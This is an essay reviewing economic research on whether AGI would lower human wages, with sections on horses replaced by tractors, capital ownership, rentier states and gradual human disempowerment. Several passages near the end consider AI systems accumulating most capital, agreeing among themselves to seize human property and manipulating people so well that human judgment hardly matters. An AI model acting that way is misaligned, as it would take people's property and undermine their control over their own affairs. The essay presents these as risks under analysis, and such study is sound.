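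This is consistent with comparative advantage, the principle that two countries gain from specialising even if one is better at everything. People would still have something to sell, but the principle doesn't guarantee them a good price for it. Restrepo argues that if people specialised in the work at which they are least bad, some bottlenecks would stay in fixed supply while everything else grew. When one trading partner becomes large enough, it produces both goods itself and so sets their relative price.

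The next step is simplest if all work is a bottleneck, so that machines do some of every kind. We can rewrite the first equation as X = (αL + Q)/α, which shows that a worker contributes exactly as much as α units of compute. All the labour and all the compute in the economy then form a single pool. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs produce twice the output, so total output is proportional to the size of the pool:

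Y = A(Q + Σ CEU·H)

H is the number of people with a given skill, and CEU, short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace one of them. Σ sums over all skills, and A is now the output from one more unit of compute. If a person can do several kinds of work, CEU refers to the one that takes the most compute to replicate. A nurse who could either update records or calm frightened patients should do whichever saves more compute, probably calming patients.

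Before AGI, more compute could make workers more productive and so raise their pay. But in this equation labour and compute are added together, so extra compute does not raise a worker's marginal product.

The wage is therefore A·CEU, the value of the compute that the worker saves. If that compute would earn $30 an hour elsewhere, competition between firms pushes the wage to $30, just as it pushes other wages towards workers' marginal product. The wage stays above zero as long as compute has other valuable uses.

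This ceiling also limits wages in jobs that machines never take over. If a kind of supplementary work paid more than the cost of the compute needed to do it, firms would automate it, so people keep these jobs only because their labor is cheap. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, presents this as a prediction about most work, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility".

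### How the labour share can vanish while the wage stays the same

Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. If we take 10^17 as the compute needed to replace one person, 8 billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10^26 operations per second. The labour share is this human compute divided by the total of human and machine compute.

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that A·CEU comes to $20,000 a year.

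| Machine compute relative to human compute | Wage per person | Total wages | Total output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $20,000 | $160 trillion | $320 trillion | 50% |
| 10 times | $20,000 | $160 trillion | $1,760 trillion | 9% |
| 100 times | $20,000 | $160 trillion | $16,160 trillion | 1% |

No worker's pay falls between the first row of the table and the last. Their share of output falls to 1 per cent because output grows about fiftyfold and all the growth goes to the owners of compute.

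The world is a long way from the first row. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate to put current capacity at about 10^21 operations per second. That equals only 10,000 of the brains in the example, and capacity would have to double about 20 times to match all 8 billion. He also cites an estimate that capacity could reach 10^54 in the long run, at which point the labour share would be practically zero. The brain figure is only a rough guide, because an AI system might need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

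### Why average wages might be higher than before AGI

Restrepo's most surprising result is that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. Suppose people earned $40,000 on average in the AGI economy but could have produced $50,000 each with the old methods. A group with the usual mix of skills could then set up a zone without AGI and work as people did before. For each person who left, the AGI economy would lose $40,000 of output and the zone would produce $50,000, so total output would rise. But in a competitive economy, production is already arranged so that no such move can raise output. The average wage therefore can't be as low as $40,000.

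The argument applies only to the average, so a translator could still lose most of her income if other people gained enough. Wages also depend heavily on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate work gradually, total wages rise throughout, and workers have time to change jobs. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, firms automate each kind of work as soon as somebody discovers how. A group of workers with a skill that machines still lack can then earn a large premium until machines learn the last thing that only this group could do.

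Something like this premium may already exist in construction. Lichtenberg cites data from the hiring platform Skillit showing that construction workers on data centres earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32 per cent more than those on other projects. They may earn more because their work is a bottleneck, as in Restrepo's model, but an ordinary building boom would also raise pay.

Wages could grow indefinitely if machines also do science. Restrepo models this case by multiplying output by a level of technology that rises with compute. The worker's marginal product then rises too, but total output rises faster, so the labour share still goes to zero. Korinek and Suh find a similar recovery in wages when they add automated research to their model. Taken literally, their equations then produce infinite output within a finite time, so they are of little use for predicting the size of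 the gain.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Restrepo's proof compares the AGI economy with a "before AGI" economy that has no compute at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, their published response, that workers today already live with partial automation, and that moving from there to full automation might not benefit them. They add that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

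This objection seems serious given the equations in Korinek and Suh. For a given level of technology, the wage in their model is the same when machines can do every task as when they can do none, but it can be several times higher in between. The wage collapse in their model is therefore compatible with Restrepo's guarantee. Workers could lose most of their pay as automation is completed and still earn as much as they would have without any automation, though few people would feel that this made up for the loss.

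Restrepo also assumes that the compute needed to replace a worker eventually stops falling. This assumption matters mainly if software improves unevenly. If better software halved the compute needed for every kind of work, each worker would save half as much compute, but each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so wages would not change. But if software became ten times better at accounting and nothing else, accountants who couldn't do other work would lose nearly nine-tenths of their pay.

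Compute may not keep growing as Restrepo assumes, either. Thompson and colleagues report that annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown, improving language models between 2014 and 2023 by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, but algorithms have limits too. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than machines for some visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. These obstacles could delay the fall in the labour share for a long time, but they give no reason to think the share would stop falling if compute kept growing.

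People's tastes could also affect wages. Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, a case much like human chess. They also note that people spend their money differently as they get richer, for example on healthcare, entertainment and education, which the assumption of constant returns leaves out. If that spending went to human workers, wages could rise with the economy, as in Hanson's exception for human services. But Thompson and colleagues show that growth could continue without limit even if machines never replaced such work.

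The assumption of competitive markets may be harder to defend. The wage equals A·CEU only if many employers compete for workers. If a handful of companies owned most of the compute, they might be able to pay less. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI systems could turn their wealth into political power and change how income is distributed, so that workers no longer receive their marginal product. People might then depend on government transfers to maintain their standard of living.

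The most doubtful assumption seems to be that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails without it, because people in the zone without AGI would need land, energy and materials and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor, an input such as minerals that investment can't increase, and give it just 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in their business-as-usual scenario. Wages fall in Hanson's model partly because he assumes diminishing returns, so that doubling every input less than doubles output, as one would expect if something else were in limited supply.

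Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the combined income from labor, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. The second argument treats workers and landowners as one group, so it doesn't show that a worker who owns no land and pays rent would be better off.

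## Could wages fall below what a person needs to live?

A wage can stay above zero, as it does in Restrepo's model, and still be too small to live on. Barnett thinks human wages will probably fall that far eventually, because the number of machines can keep growing while the supply of land is fixed. More hopeful writers often appeal to comparative advantage. Both sides also argue about farm horses, which were repeatedly put to new work during a century and a half of mechanisation and then lost nearly all of it in about forty years.

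### What comparative advantage proves

People have a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than their trading partner would. Suppose Anna can make four loaves of bread or one shirt in a day, and a machine can make 100 loaves or 100 shirts. The machine is better at both. But Anna gives up a quarter of a shirt for each loaf she bakes, while the machine's owner gives up a whole shirt for each loaf the machine bakes. Anna should therefore bake and leave the sewing to the machine.

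If Anna and the machine's owner trade at two loaves for a shirt, Anna gets two shirts for her four loaves, but she could have sewn only one in a day. The owner gets two loaves for each shirt, but the machine could have baked only one in the time it took to sew the shirt. Both gain, even though the machine outperforms Anna at everything.

The price of a shirt can't fall below one loaf, because the owner would then switch the machine to baking. Anna can therefore get at most four shirts for a day's work, which is still worth only four loaves. If food and rent cost her five loaves a day, she can't live on what she earns, even when shirts are at their cheapest.

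So comparative advantage guarantees that Anna does better by trading than by working alone with the same resources, but not that she has enough to eat. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though they too have a comparative advantage in something. The example also assumes that Anna keeps her own oven and wheat field. If she rents the field and machine owners bid up the rent, she could end up poorer than she was before the machines arrived.

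Barnett accepts that a person willing to work for almost nothing can always find a job, but asks whether the job would pay enough to buy food. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, which economists call the lump of labour fallacy and often attribute to people who worry about automation.

### Barnett's model

Barnett starts from a standard equation for output:

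Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

Y, A, L and K again stand for output, technology, labour and capital. W is land, or any other essential fixed factor. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. We would expect the same if somebody could build an exact copy of the Earth, with the same people, tools and fields. Since nobody can, W stays fixed, though L and K may grow.

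The wage is again labour's marginal product, which here is

wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b · W^c

If AGI can do everything a worker does, each new machine adds to labour, L. If labour and capital both grow by a factor m, the labour term multiplies the wage by m^(a−1) and the capital term multiplies it by m^b. Because the exponents a, b and c add up to 1, the wage is multiplied by m^(−c) overall, so it always falls.

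For example, suppose labour and capital grow a thousandfold and c is 0.1. The wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−0.1), or about 0.5, so it roughly halves unless A doubles, which is a mild effect for so much growth. If pay starts at about twenty times subsistence, a rough figure for the industrial age, and technology stands still, labour and capital would have to grow about ten trillion times before scarce land alone pushed wages down to subsistence. With c at 0.2, the figure is about three million times.

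Wages could fall much faster if capital didn't keep up. If a is 0.6 and labour alone grows a thousandfold, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−0.4), a fall of about 94 per cent. Barnett considers a shortage of capital plausible because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and many permits. He admits that this version of the argument is imprecise, since AGI could also help to build railways and improve technology.

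In the first example, where labour and capital grow a thousandfold and the wage halves, the same equation implies that the rent on an acre of land rises about 500-fold, so a worker could rent only a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology of the kind A represents wouldn't help, because it raises rents as much as wages. People who live on wages would need some way to feed themselves from far less land, such as much higher yields or food made in factories. Barnett imagines a similar problem, in which AGI systems use so much land for computer hardware that food becomes too expensive for anyone who lives by working, a possibility that also matters for extinction.

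### Innovation and its limits

Barnett expects two phases. In the first, technology is still far from its physical limits, and a larger population of machines and people produces more inventions. Technology (A) could then improve fast enough to outweigh the scarcity of land, and wages might keep rising for many years after AGI.

In the second regime, innovation runs out. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Since that seems physically impossible, productivity must eventually stop growing. If machines keep multiplying after that, wages fall.

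Before the Industrial Revolution, populations grew faster than farming improved, and wages stayed near subsistence. If wages fell too low, workers starved, labour became scarce and pay recovered. Under complete substitution, machines can replace the missing workers, so pay doesn't recover and can fall as low as the cost of keeping a machine running. If a machine can do a person's work with less energy than it takes to feed that person, wages can settle below what the person needs to live.

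Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. These are personal guesses rather than results of the equation, and they already allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and a period in which people don't trust AI systems to manage. The 2045 estimate seems hard to justify by scarce land, given how much growth that would take, so it must depend mostly on machines multiplying faster than other capital. The 2125 estimate is also surprising, because Barnett thinks technology is still far from its limits. AGI would have to speed up innovation so much that most remaining discoveries are made within a century, or machines would have to multiply even faster than technology improves.

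He is also forecasting wages, not welfare. People could live comfortably on dividends, government payments or charity. He is optimistic overall, although he doesn't rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

Some critics ask why Barnett counts AGI as labour, since machines are normally capital and more capital raises wages in his equation. Power looms replaced weavers and electric street lights replaced lamplighters, yet pay went up. But those machines still needed people to run, repair and supply them. A machine that can do everything a worker can counts as extra labour, even if accountants classify it as capital. Barnett therefore seems right about complete substitution, but his critics may well be right about the years before it, when they expect people to move up into management, with programmers directing teams of AI systems and writers editing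 articles written by AI. Under complete substitution, machines would do these jobs too.

The same critics think it absurd to worry about wages in a civilisation that has reached the limits of physics, because it could meet everyone's needs with almost no effort. It probably could, but these critics expect people to live off what they own, which Barnett also considers likely. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and neither offers much reassurance to someone who owns nothing and depends on a wage.

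### What happened to working horses

For a long time, machines increased the demand for horses. On the canals that spread across England from about 1750, a horse could pull roughly fifty times as much as it could on a road. Cheaper transport attracted so much more traffic that overall demand for horses held up, although some people had expected canals to put them out of work. Railways seemed a greater threat, as the number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

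Someone who studied this record in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that machines create at least as much work for horses as they destroy. In the United States, the evidence for that conclusion grew stronger over the next fifteen years, as the number of horses and mules rose from 21.5 million in 1900 to 26.5 million in 1915 (Kilby 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*).

Then the petrol engine replaced horses, first in the cities. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses kept off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Farms took longer because the tractors of the 1900s were enormous and could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. Even in 1915 a tractor maker told farmers in a sales booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs. The first general-purpose tractor that could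 work among row crops, the Farmall, appeared in 1924, and in the 1930s rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for anything.

The table combines Kilby's count of horses and mules with Olmstead and Rhode's estimate of how much of the pulling power on American farms came from tractors.

| Year | Horses and mules | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
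|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 97% |

By 1954 American farms had more tractors (4.69 million) than horses and mules (about 4.1 million), according to Southeast AgNet (2026). Many of the remaining animals did little work. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) found that about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year.

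Horse prices fell well before horses disappeared. After inflation, a grown horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915. In one group of southern states, only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices had already halved since 1920. Olmstead and Rhode explain that northern farms and cities no longer needed their horses, which pushed down prices in the South as well. Tractor dealers in California shipped southern buyers the horses they had taken in part exchange. Human wages could fall in much the same way if people who lost their jobs to machines moved into trades that machines couldn't yet do.

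Comparative advantage didn't save the horse, because a horse costs money to keep. Suppose a tractor can plough ten acres a day or move 100 tons of goods one mile, while a horse can plough one acre or move four tons the same distance. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Each acre it ploughs frees the tractor for a tenth of a day, in which the tractor can move ten tons. If the farmer earns 50 cents from moving those ten tons and spends 60 cents a day on the horse, he is better off getting rid of it.

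Feed did become cheaper as tractors spread, partly because fewer horses were eating it. This slowed the switch to tractors but didn't stop it. A horse also needs shelter, a vet and the farmer's time, and tractors did little to make those cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that in 1944 tractors saved American farmers about 760 million hours of caring for animals. People may be better placed than horses were. If machines did all the work, they would also build the houses and provide the medical care, so the cost of keeping a person alive could fall a long way, although the cost of land and energy might not.

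### What became of the animals

Most of the decline happened because people stopped breeding horses. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising one and call the ratio "Dobbin's q", after a similar measure in finance. If raising a horse costs $100 and it sells for $80, the ratio is 0.8. A farmer might keep the horses he has at that price, but a breeder would lose money by raising more. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a permanent 10 per cent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts, relative to all horses, by about 7 to 9 per cent.

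Breeders reacted quickly, and by 1931 they were producing only about half the 1.3 million colts a year needed to keep numbers steady. The average age of American working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935, long before the animals disappeared.

Slaughter became common only later. Csorba reports that in 1940 the number of horses and mules on farms fell by 314,000, while federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000, equal to 6 per cent of that fall. By 1956 the figure was 49 per cent, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Csorba's figures show that from 1940 to 1958 about 3.4 million animals were slaughtered, while the number of horses and mules fell by 11.4 million. Olmstead and Rhode note that many farmers also kept their old horses because they were fond of them.

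Horses survived, and their numbers have risen since the 1950s, now that people keep them mainly for riding and sport. Kilby cites an industry estimate of 9.2 million American horses in 2003, although other counts are much lower. Almost all of these horses have jobs that only a horse can do, because people ride them for the experience rather than for cheap transport.

### Are people like horses?

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that people are not in the position horses were in, partly because engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, while AI and people are imperfect substitutes. An AI system that can do the work of ten programmers is a perfect substitute for people only if it can also do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Tabarrok expects AI's abilities to be much more uneven. Even workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes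 for each other, and these workers are far more alike than people and computers.

When abilities are uneven, more machines make people more productive, because each person can free a machine for the work it does best. But Tabarrok concedes this may not raise wages. Machines could make the things people produce so abundant that their price falls by more than output per worker rises.

The comparison with engines is also historically doubtful. Tabarrok thinks that engines beat horses by about the same margin at every task, but Olmstead and Rhode describe decades in which tractors were good at ploughing and useless for many other jobs. Tractors eventually replaced horses despite having long been an imperfect substitute for them. Machines' advantage over people could also vary by task, even under complete substitution. For example, a machine might be a thousand times cheaper than a person at accounting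 but only twice as cheap at nursing. People would then work as nurses, but they could earn at most half of what a nurse's work costs today, and less as machines improved.

Another reply to Tabarrok is that AI workers are easy to copy. Raising and educating a human worker takes about twenty years and, by one rough estimate, costs $300,000, whereas starting another copy of an AI worker might take twenty minutes. The usual argument from comparative advantage assumes a fixed number of workers. With only one machine, Anna's baking is valuable because it frees the machine to sew. But if the owner can run another machine for two loaves a day, the four loaves Anna bakes in a day save him only a twenty-fifth of a machine's daily work. If he supplies the flour, he has no reason to pay her more than a twelfth of a loaf for the day.

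Tabarrok's best evidence against this is that wages rose over the past few centuries even as population growth and better transport made workers compete with vast numbers of other people, who are much closer substitutes for them than AI is. Wages rose because technology and capital grew faster than the supply of labour. But human populations grow slowly, which gives investors time to build more factories and houses. An AI workforce could grow as fast as factories could make chips and power stations could supply the electricity. That growth would still take time, so the ability to copy workers makes low wages more likely, but not immediate.

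Tabarrok's second argument is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. Food is far cheaper than it once was, but farmers still earn a living because a tractor lets each of them produce so much more. This difference is probably the main reason why two centuries of automation were so much better for people than for horses. People can also learn new trades and invent new ones. But the argument applies only as long as the tractor needs a driver. Under complete substitution, the tractor drives itself and machines learn any new trade as well, so a person looking for work is in much the same position as the horse.

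His third argument is that people own the machines. The profits from tractors went to farmers and consumers, who spent little of the money on anything horses could make. People who own AI can use their profits to pay other people for work, especially for hand-made goods and services that customers want from a human. But Tabarrok worries that AI could produce some irresistible new good, such as status symbols in a virtual world, that absorbs most of people's income. He considers this unlikely, along with a future in which fairly expensive robots replace many workers without making the economy much richer.

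The differences between people and horses most likely to survive complete substitution are ownership, political rights and control over having children. Horses owned nothing, couldn't vote and bred only when their owners expected to profit. A person who owns shares in the machines doesn't need a wage, and one who can vote may be able to get an income from the state. Neither advantage makes human work more valuable, so wages could still fall below subsistence. People without property would then depend on governments and owners who no longer needed their work.

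## Would economies and governments still serve people they no longer need?

The best reply to fears about falling wages is that people could live on dividends or government payments instead. That would depend on who owned the machines and on whether governments kept supporting people whose work and taxes they no longer needed.

### Living on capital

Even small savings could grow quickly. Machines now need workers to run them, so owners who keep buying machines gain less and less from each new one. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect this to end once machines can do all the work, and they think interest rates would then probably be many times higher than 5 per cent. Someone who invested $10,000 at 20 per cent a year after inflation and reinvested the income would have about $383,000 after 20 years, compared with about $26,500 at 5 per cent. The $383,000 could then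 pay her about $77,000 a year without shrinking.

But she has to live on something else for those 20 years. If she has already lost her wage and takes out $3,000 a year, the $10,000 runs out after about six years, even with a 20 per cent annual return. Capital can replace wages only for people who start with a fair amount of it, or whose wages last long enough for it to grow.

A return of 20 per cent may also be optimistic. In a reply to the essay, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht points out that the rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, lose 30 per cent of their value each year. A chip would then have to earn 50 per cent of its price each year to give its owner a 20 per cent return. Albrecht also thinks returns might fall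 as capital accumulates, so that capital's share of income stops rising at perhaps 60 or 70 per cent. This second argument assumes that human work still contributes something, so it applies mainly to the years before complete substitution.

Many people have nothing to invest, so even a 20 per cent return would earn them nothing. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of American households own 1 per cent of publicly traded shares, while the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent. Houses make up about half the wealth of poorer Americans, and Trammell and Patel doubt that automation would add much to the value of a cheap house, because it doesn't help to produce chips, robots or energy. The house would still give its owner somewhere to live, which could matter a lot if rents rose.

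Trammell and Patel are mainly worried about inequality. Their title alludes to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt this. They think he was wrong about the past, because as long as machines needed workers, accumulating capital raised wages and lowered interest rates. After full automation this correction no longer happens, and differences in saving compound. If two people start with equal wealth and earn 20 per cent a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half her income, the first is nearly six times as rich after 20 years.

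Inequality between countries could be harder to reduce than inequality within them. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing machines and know-how for their underused workers to use. Full automation would remove the advantage of having those workers. People in a country with little capital might then own no shares and have a government with little to tax.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, doesn't think inequality is a problem in itself. He would happily let other people own galaxies if he and everyone else were rich and safe, and he notes that a very small tax would be enough to support everybody. In the earlier illustration where machines have a hundred times the computing power of all human brains, output is $16,160 trillion a year, so a 1 per cent tax would give each of 8 billion people about $20,000 a year.

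The tax may be harder to collect than to afford. Trammell and Patel favour a global tax on capital because investors can move capital abroad much more easily than workers can move themselves. An investor who earns a 5 per cent return and puts all new investment into the country with the lower tax will have twice as much capital there as in the other country after about a decade. At a return of 100 per cent, it takes a year. Albrecht adds that taxing capital too early would hurt workers, who would have fewer machines to work with while their work still mattered.

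### What would protect ownership?

This reply assumes that people would keep what they own. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning aristocracy held almost all the capital in most societies. English landowners then lost power to entrepreneurs because industry created new kinds of wealth. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) uses this history to argue that people could start with all the capital and still lose their position without any violent upheaval.

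A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* applied this argument to AI in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. New kinds of capital would appear quickly, investors couldn't buy a share of everything, and AI systems would be better than people at identifying which assets were worth having. The human share of capital could then fall towards zero. This seems plausible, but the landowners' decline is better evidence for a loss of influence than for poverty, since most of them didn't go hungry.

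AI systems could own capital only if the law, or whatever had replaced it, allowed them to. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they would find it hard to trade and do business without property, but that if they could own it, they would probably end up with nearly all of it, because they would invest better than people. They might also agree among themselves to respect one another's property and seize ours. He points out that groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often lost their wealth this way.

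Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, on whether human property law would bind a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Yudkowsky compares relying on that to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. This is a fair objection if the machines pursue their own aims. If they reliably obey their owners, property law could still protect those owners, but everyone else would depend on what the owners and their governments chose to do.

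Trammell and Patel recognise that a ruling elite with a robot army could suppress a revolution much more easily than past rulers could. They still think democracy could survive, because power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce. For example, a worker whose labour nobody needs could threaten to release an engineered virus. They hope people would find a less dangerous way to share power, much as people started going to the gym when their jobs no longer kept them fit.

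The same commenter replies that a virus endangers people far more than it endangers a state that runs on machines. If such threats did work, governments would have a reason to want fewer people, or to guard them more closely. This seems right. The gym comparison is more useful because it suggests that people would have to create new sources of influence on purpose, but Trammell and Patel don't say what those would be.

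### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why governments and companies serve ordinary people. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because every known society has depended on people in this way. Even a dictator who holds no elections needs farmers, clerks and soldiers, and can't let all of them starve.

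Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas gain by supplying it, and she can usually pay because she does work that other people want. If she loses her wage and nothing replaces it, she also loses her influence over what companies produce.

Companies would still need customers, but those customers could be other companies and the people who own them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a possible economy in which firms trade land, energy, robots and computing capacity among themselves while their owners pursue projects such as settling Mars. A power company might do better than ever in such an economy, though a café chain would lose its market.

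Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace people with AI. A firm that waits for a person to approve each decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Firms that employ people must also meet minimum wage, safety and social contribution requirements, and few comparable requirements apply to AI. People may also stop training for work that machines seem likely to take over, which would leave fewer skilled workers and make replacement more attractive.

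Relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, might look like prosperity for a long time. Dividends or transfers could keep people comfortable while almost all production went into computing facilities and other things AI systems use. In absolute disempowerment, machines would outbid people for land and energy, or companies would stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on, so food could become unaffordable even if entertainment became almost free.

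**Culture.** Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" for beliefs and customs as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. This protection was weak, and many harmful beliefs lasted for centuries. But if AI systems could create, pass on and select ideas, an ideology could spread even while it destroyed the people who believed in it.

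An early example of behaviour passing from one AI system to others is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and later models were trained on the text. Some models from other companies now adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading, so the case is weak evidence that machines would sustain a culture on their own.

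Indigenous peoples in North America better illustrate relative disempowerment. Modern tools have helped many of their artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture might thrive in the same way beside a much larger machine culture. Under absolute disempowerment, people would no longer understand or benefit from the culture around them, and AI systems might manipulate them so effectively that their judgment hardly mattered.

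Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why governments educate people and give them political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, for instance, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. Dependence on people also limits what a government can order, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

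AI could weaken all these limits at once. Tax revenue would come from machines, robots would follow orders, and surveillance could detect protests before they started. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. In the most extreme case, a government might come to treat its citizens as a security risk to manage.

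### How one failure could spread to the others

Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, so these systems might correct each other. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that gained from replacing people could do the same, and each success would give it more money for the next attempt.

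Attempts to correct the problem can also move it elsewhere. If people lose their wages and the government supports them, they depend on its payments while it no longer needs their taxes. They may be well fed, but the government now has economic leverage over them. This seriously weakens the reply that people could live on transfers, because their welfare would depend on the government staying well disposed toward them.

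Kulveit and colleagues propose several remedies. Statisticians could measure how much income goes to AI systems and how many major company decisions AI makes. Laws could require human oversight, restrict what AI systems may own and tax AI revenue. AI delegates could represent people in negotiations too fast or complex for them to follow. But the more money such limits cost, the more firms gain by evading them, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see these limits mostly as stopgaps and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

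### Evidence from oil states

The claim about governments is the easiest to test, because some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their money from sources other than their people's work. Oil provides about 75 per cent of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30 per cent in Norway, while mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

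Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine think this is partly because rulers who can sell oil gain little from educating people. They expect an "intelligence curse" if AI replaces workers, because governments and companies would then lose their financial reason to invest in people. It could be worse than the resource curse because AI, unlike oil, doesn't run out, so rulers would have less reason to develop other industries. AI could also run the ministries and army, which an oil state still needs people to do.

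The evidence on public spending is mixed. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, each then spent decades under a single autocrat, and each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell 94 per cent, from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell 59 per cent, from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

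Two countries are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, but they do show that resource income alone doesn't determine the outcome. Eibl and Hertog think the threat of revolt explains the difference. They expect oil-rich rulers to enrich a small group when they face no such threat, but a credible one can make them buy support with public services. Drago and Laine accept this explanation for Oman and most Gulf monarchies, but argue that a government with AI surveillance and drones would have less to fear and could take the services away again.

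Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine don't report the size of the effect, so it's hard to judge how much weight the finding deserves. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they also argue that people who pay no tax make fewer demands on their government. That argument is reasonable but mostly theoretical, and neither work measures how much difference taxation makes.

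Norway is the best-known exception. It put its oil money into a national fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the healthiest, best educated and richest in the world. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden warns other countries against assuming they could copy this, because Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, and already had honest officials, working courts and an active press.

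This is more encouraging for today's established democracies than Drago and Laine suggest, since they too would have their institutions in place before the new income arrived. But Norway's government still gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from other sources, and Norwegians still staff its offices, courts and army. Norway's success shows that a democracy can handle a large income that few people work for, but not what would happen if the government needed nobody's work at all.

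The comparison with oil states could also understate how much wealth rulers would share. Most oil states have a limited income to divide, while full automation might make it possible to support everyone for about 1 per cent of output. A ruler who would never give up a third of his revenue might give up a hundredth to avoid trouble or out of kindness. Mowshowitz expects most small groups controlling such an economy to share some of the wealth but keep the power.

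### Would people let it happen?

People might resist long before they became powerless. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for counting only feedback that makes disempowerment worse. Job losses, for example, weaken workers' political influence, which makes further job losses easier. But they can also produce strikes, new parties and laws that slow automation down. Given how people have reacted to earlier technologies, Jedlička thinks a society is unlikely to slide into powerlessness without a serious fight.

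The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. He gives more weight to what can follow when organised groups adopt a diagnosis of society's problems, as socialist movements did with Marx's account of industrial society. AI already faces some organised opposition, including hunger strikes and the American screenwriters' campaign for rules on its use. Many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

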